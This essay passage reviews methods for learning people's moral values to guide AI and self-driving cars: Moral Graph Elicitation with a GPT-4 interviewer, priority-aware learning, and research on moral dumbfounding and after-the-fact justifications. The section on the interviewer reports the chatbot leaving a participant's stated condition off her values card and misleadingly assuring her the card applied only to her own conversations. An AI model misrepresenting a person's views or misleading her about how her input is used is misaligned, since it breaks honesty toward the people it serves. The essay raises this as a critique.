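Interviews cost more than surveys, so the kidney researchers suggest combining surveys with short interviews. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a language model conduct the interviews. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, collects people's values instead of their choices. They designed it to decide how a chatbot should answer difficult questions, but it could also apply to other moral decisions.

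On one definition, a value is a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and considers important in themselves. Someone choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because it reflects what the person cares about in the friendship.

Participants first picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, or one about what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used. Participants said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and a GPT-4 chatbot asked follow-up questions. If a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time when the participant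 had lived by the value, or about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to.

The chatbot then wrote a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for instance, lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest and opportunities to guide them towards their passions. Participants could ask for changes. If the program matched the value to an existing card, it showed the participant that card instead and asked how well it fitted.

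In the next stage, participants compared other people's values. Each participant read three stories, written by GPT-4, about someone who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call value A wiser than value B in some context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B, because A makes clear what was important about B or balances it against other concerns. For example, participants agreed that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, since both values aim at a child's sense of achievement. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because moving between those two is a change of focus.

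When a majority agreed that a change was a gain in wisdom, the program drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. Each arrow applies only in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. To find the best value for a context, the researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives more credit for an arrow from a highly ranked value. If people judge A wiser than B, C and D, and E wiser than A, then E ranks first even though it has only one arrow pointing to it and A has three, because E's arrow comes from a highly ranked value. Klingefjord and colleagues prefer this to averaging, which they think would discard what people learn as their values develop.

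They tried the method on 500 Americans, a sample representative in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, in which the arrows led back to where they started. 97% of participants arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt well represented. Participants also rated the process more highly than two comparison groups rated Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's comments.

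Other results are harder to interpret. Participants were as likely to endorse cards written for a different question (38.3%) as cards written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that values carry over to new situations, but the cards might also be vague enough to suit almost any question. The program had selected cards that resembled the participant's own, which would have made endorsement more likely in both cases.

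They also hoped that the graph would bring out the values of people with relevant experience. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and their most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one value, which came up in about 13 conversations.

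### Does the interviewer shape the values?

Klingefjord and colleagues published one conversation in full, and it is somewhat concerning. The participant first wrote that the girl would be committing murder, because life is sacred to God. After several questions, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that this should apply only to Christians, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot assured her that the card concerned only her own conversations with ChatGPT, but she said no again. When it asked once more, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

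The card omits her condition and her belief that abortion is killing. The reassurance was also misleading, because the researchers want to use such graphs to guide a model that many people share. A human interviewer could have made the same mistakes, but this interviewer had to fit every answer into the card format, which favours personal guidance over claims about what is right for everyone.

Klingefjord and colleagues see this as an advantage because they think many conflicts disappear once people stop repeating political slogans and describe what they care about. That is plausible for someone who picked up a slogan without much thought. But many people believe on reflection that a fetus has a right to life, or that a woman has a right to decide, and both are views about how everyone should be treated. If the cards leave such views out, some of the agreement about abortion comes from how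 a value was defined.

The stories about becoming wiser are another possible source of bias. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change sound like a plausible improvement, so participants were judging the story as well as the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and that the size of this effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by writing stories in both directions for the same two values and assigning them at random. If most readers agreed that the person had become wiser in either direction, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling. This matters more with PageRank, because a single arrow can decide which value ranks first.

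After the study, 89% of participants agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position, between one that others considered wiser and one that they considered less wise. Klingefjord and colleagues at one point describe this as participants endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own, but participants could have thought the position was fair without agreeing that the other value was wiser.

### Would people accept the result of reflection?

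In 2022, researchers asked roughly 1,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk a more general version of this question. Participants rated seven descriptions of a good social policy: one that comes from elected representatives, from experts, from a debate between well-intentioned experts, or from very long thought, or one that maximises happiness, has most people's consent, or has the approval of the participant's friends and family.

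The researchers then asked about a future society in which everyone is well-meaning, well educated and much smarter than the smartest people today. On average, participants agreed more with each method when asked about it in that society. They agreed less if the method led to the opposite of their own moral beliefs, and less still if it contradicted their view of abortion. Even then, average agreement stayed positive for every method except asking friends and family.

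This suggests that many people would tolerate a policy they disagree with if they trusted how others had arrived at it. The researchers themselves call the evidence mild, because people tend to agree with whatever statements a survey offers. The sample was not representative, and no question mentioned AI. Participants also mostly expected these methods to produce results closer to their own views, and the more strongly they expected this, the more they tended to approve of the methods.

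The same participants did not expect reflection to change their moral views much. More than 80% thought it unlikely that they would change their mind about a moral belief in the next ten years. Most of those who considered early abortion acceptable said they would still think so if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. People may therefore accept reflection as a way of making policy without coming to believe its conclusions. For example, someone might accept a rule that cars should not favour the young because experts agreed on it after debate, but still believe that cars should favour them.

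### Using stated priorities to interpret choices

Moral Graph Elicitation ranks values but does not measure how much of one value a person would give up for another. Researchers can infer these trade-offs from people's choices if they know which priorities lie behind them. Flanigan and Si propose *priority-aware learning*, in which researchers first ask people for their priorities, because they proved that choices about single cases fail to reveal some priorities and misrepresent others.

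The program would first ask the person to describe how a policy should and should not behave. It would turn each priority in the description into a formula that scores whole policies, then ask the person to choose between pairs of options. After a choice, it could ask why, add any new priority that came up, and reinterpret the earlier answers with that priority included.

Take the earlier example of someone who wants Ada to get 60% of the food parcels and Bo 40%. With two parcels to give, that priority favoured giving Ada the first one by 0.20 on average. Suppose the person also says that food should go to whoever is hungrier, and let $w$ be the weight on hunger and $1-w$ the weight on the 60:40 split. Bo is slightly hungrier, which counts 0.10 in his favour, but the person still chooses Ada. Leaving noise aside, the program can infer that

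$$0.20(1-w) > 0.10w, \quad\text{so}\quad w < \tfrac{2}{3}$$

In another case Bo is much hungrier, which counts 0.40 in his favour, and the person chooses him. Now $0.40w > 0.20(1-w)$, so $w$ must be more than 1/3. Further choices would narrow the range. Because the program takes the 60:40 target into account, it would also give Ada and Bo one parcel each when they were equally hungry, instead of giving both to Ada.

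Earlier research on *value inference* also tries to learn people's values from both their choices and their written reasons. Flanigan and Si describe work by Liscio, Siebert and their colleagues in which each value is a short label, such as "cost-effectiveness", and the program estimates how important each value is to a person. Participants choose directly between a few whole policies, so they do not have to guess what happens in other cases. But the model adds up the values to reach a decision, which hides any conflict between them.

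Flanigan and Si would use a language model only to help people put their priorities into words. The estimates would stay in a separate model that the person could inspect and correct. This would partly protect against an interviewer that rewrites what people say, but somebody still has to translate "treat people fairly" into a formula. Flanigan and Si accept that mistakes are likely here, and suggest that the program treat its translation as uncertain and ask again when a different translation would change a decision.

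Flanigan and Si have not tested the procedure on people, and it still could not recover the weight on a priority that cancels out of the choices. It also assumes that people will mention the priorities that matter most to them. Flanigan and Si consider this reasonable, but psychologists have found important cases where the assumption seems to fail.

### Reasons invented after the fact

The best-known evidence comes from *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), in which about 5,000 website visitors judged trolley problems. Among those who saw the relevant case first, 89% approved of Denise turning a train onto a side track, as in Switch, and only 11% approved of Frank pushing a man in front of a train, as in Footbridge.

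The researchers then looked at how people who approved of Denise's act but not Frank's explained the difference. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it mentioned any factual difference between the cases and gave it as the reason. For example, Frank uses the man's body to stop the train, whereas Denise would save the five even if the side track were empty. Of the 330 explanations they analysed, only 30% met this lenient standard. Others said it was a gut feeling, or cited the number of lives in one case and the wrongness of killing in the other without explaining why the principle changed. Even among people who had read moral philosophy, only 41% gave a sufficient explanation.

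That 30% depends on which answers the researchers left out. They excluded 267 of the 597 people because their explanations were blank or added an assumption, such as that a man's body could not stop a train. Someone who believed this had a good reason to condemn Frank. If all 267 lacked a sufficient reason, the figure would be 17%, and if all of them had one, it would be 61%. Many people evidently could not explain their judgments, but it is less certain that most could not.

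A second pair of cases isolated the *principle of double effect*, which holds that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means is not. In both cases a man throws a switch. In the first, the train stops by hitting a person, and in the second, it stops by hitting an object with a person standing in front of it. Fifty-six percent of people judged the first acceptable, and 72% the second. Few people who saw both in one session judged them differently, so Hauser and colleagues contacted participants again about 20 weeks later on average and showed them the case they had not seen. Of the 68 people whose two judgments followed the principle, 45 gave explanations that at least one of the researchers discounted. Only three of the remaining 23 gave a sufficient reason.

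Hauser and colleagues suggest that people follow the principle without being aware of it. But people often reverse their judgments of trolley problems within a week, and these two judgments were months apart. Some of the 23 may have changed their minds about a close case, and would then have been trying to explain a distinction they had never drawn. The difference between 56% and 72% shows that the distinction affected some people's judgments, but not that it affected these 23.

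People can state some moral principles better than others. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, tested three. When asked for their reasons, participants generally cited the principles that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions and that harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. They did not generally cite the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. A program that relied on stated priorities would therefore be most likely to miss principles that people follow without noticing.

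People show *moral dumbfounding* when they hold on to a judgment after running out of reasons for it. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the original experiment, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told students stories, including one about consensual incest between siblings. The interviewer rejected each reason a student gave. When students worried about birth defects, for instance, the interviewer pointed out that the siblings had used contraception. Many students eventually ran out of reasons but still thought the act was wrong, which Haidt took as a sign that reasons had not produced the judgment.

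The original study had only 30 participants and never appeared in a journal. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* notes doubts about whether participants accepted that the incest was harmless. A participant might have still believed that it would hurt the siblings but given up arguing. Edward Royzman and colleagues later gave participants a list of reasons and found that dumbfounding almost disappeared once they excluded everyone who endorsed one. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, reply that endorsing a reason from a list does not show that it caused the judgment. In their earlier work, some dumbfounding remained when they used stricter criteria for excluding people.

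McHugh and colleagues also tested people in China, India and a group of mainly Middle Eastern and North African countries, and included a version of Footbridge. After reading counterarguments, participants could say that there was nothing wrong with the act, that it was wrong and they had a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they could not think of a reason. Of those who still called the push wrong, between 28% and 34% in each sample said they could not think of a reason. Some of them may have had one but not wanted to type it out, since the survey asked for it on the next page. Others may have claimed a reason they did not have.

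McHugh and colleagues expect dumbfounding wherever people have learned that something is wrong without discussing why. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* gives taboos as the typical example, because people condemn them but avoid discussing them. If this is right, people should have better access to their reasons on matters they argue about. That would make people's stated reasons more useful in dilemmas about self-driving cars, since most people have heard arguments about jaywalking and about what children can be blamed for, but few have discussed pushing a man off a bridge.

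People may also rationalise less when they have nothing at stake. According to *Moral judgment as information processing*, most of the evidence that people reason towards conclusions they already favour comes from judgments about themselves. But moral views can also bias later reasoning, so people may still rationalise when the dilemma is about strangers.

An invented reason is worthless as an explanation of why somebody made a choice, but it can be a sincere statement of what they are prepared to stand by, even if they thought of it a moment ago. Cushman and Greene (2011) observe that philosophers also build principles to fit their intuitions about cases, and that this may be continuous with ordinary rationalisation, a comparison they call unflattering. Researchers can test whether someone stands by a principle by showing them a new case where it has a consequence they may not like.

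### The girl and the elderly woman again

Our Moral Machine visitor spared a girl crossing on red and let an elderly woman crossing on green die. If an interviewer asked why, he might say that the girl had most of her life ahead of her. Several people in the kidney interviews favoured younger patients for that reason, and it applies equally well to the car dilemma. Others favoured younger patients because older ones face more complications from surgery, which is no reason to spare the girl. A weight on age fitted to their kidney choices would predict that they would spare her too, but a researcher who knew their reasons would know not to rely on that prediction.

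Two interviewees wanted age to count only against patients who were much older than others. Someone with that view might spare the girl but refuse to choose by age between women of 30 and 40.

The visitor's choices are still a better guide than his stated reasons to how much youth matters to him, and to any preference he would be ashamed to admit. But he may have spared the girl because the elderly woman was in the car's lane and he thinks cars should not swerve. If so, he could probably say that, since people readily cite the difference between acting and not acting.

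An interviewer can learn the most when a respondent's choices conflict with his reasons. Suppose he says he spared a girl who crossed on red because children are not to blame for running a red light, but he then also spares a woman of 30 who does the same. The interviewer can ask him about the conflict. The respondent might add that younger people have more years to live, which would explain both choices. He might decide that he was wrong to spare the woman, in which case his stated reason is a better guide than his choice to how he wants a car to behave. Or he might conclude that a car should not consider age at all.
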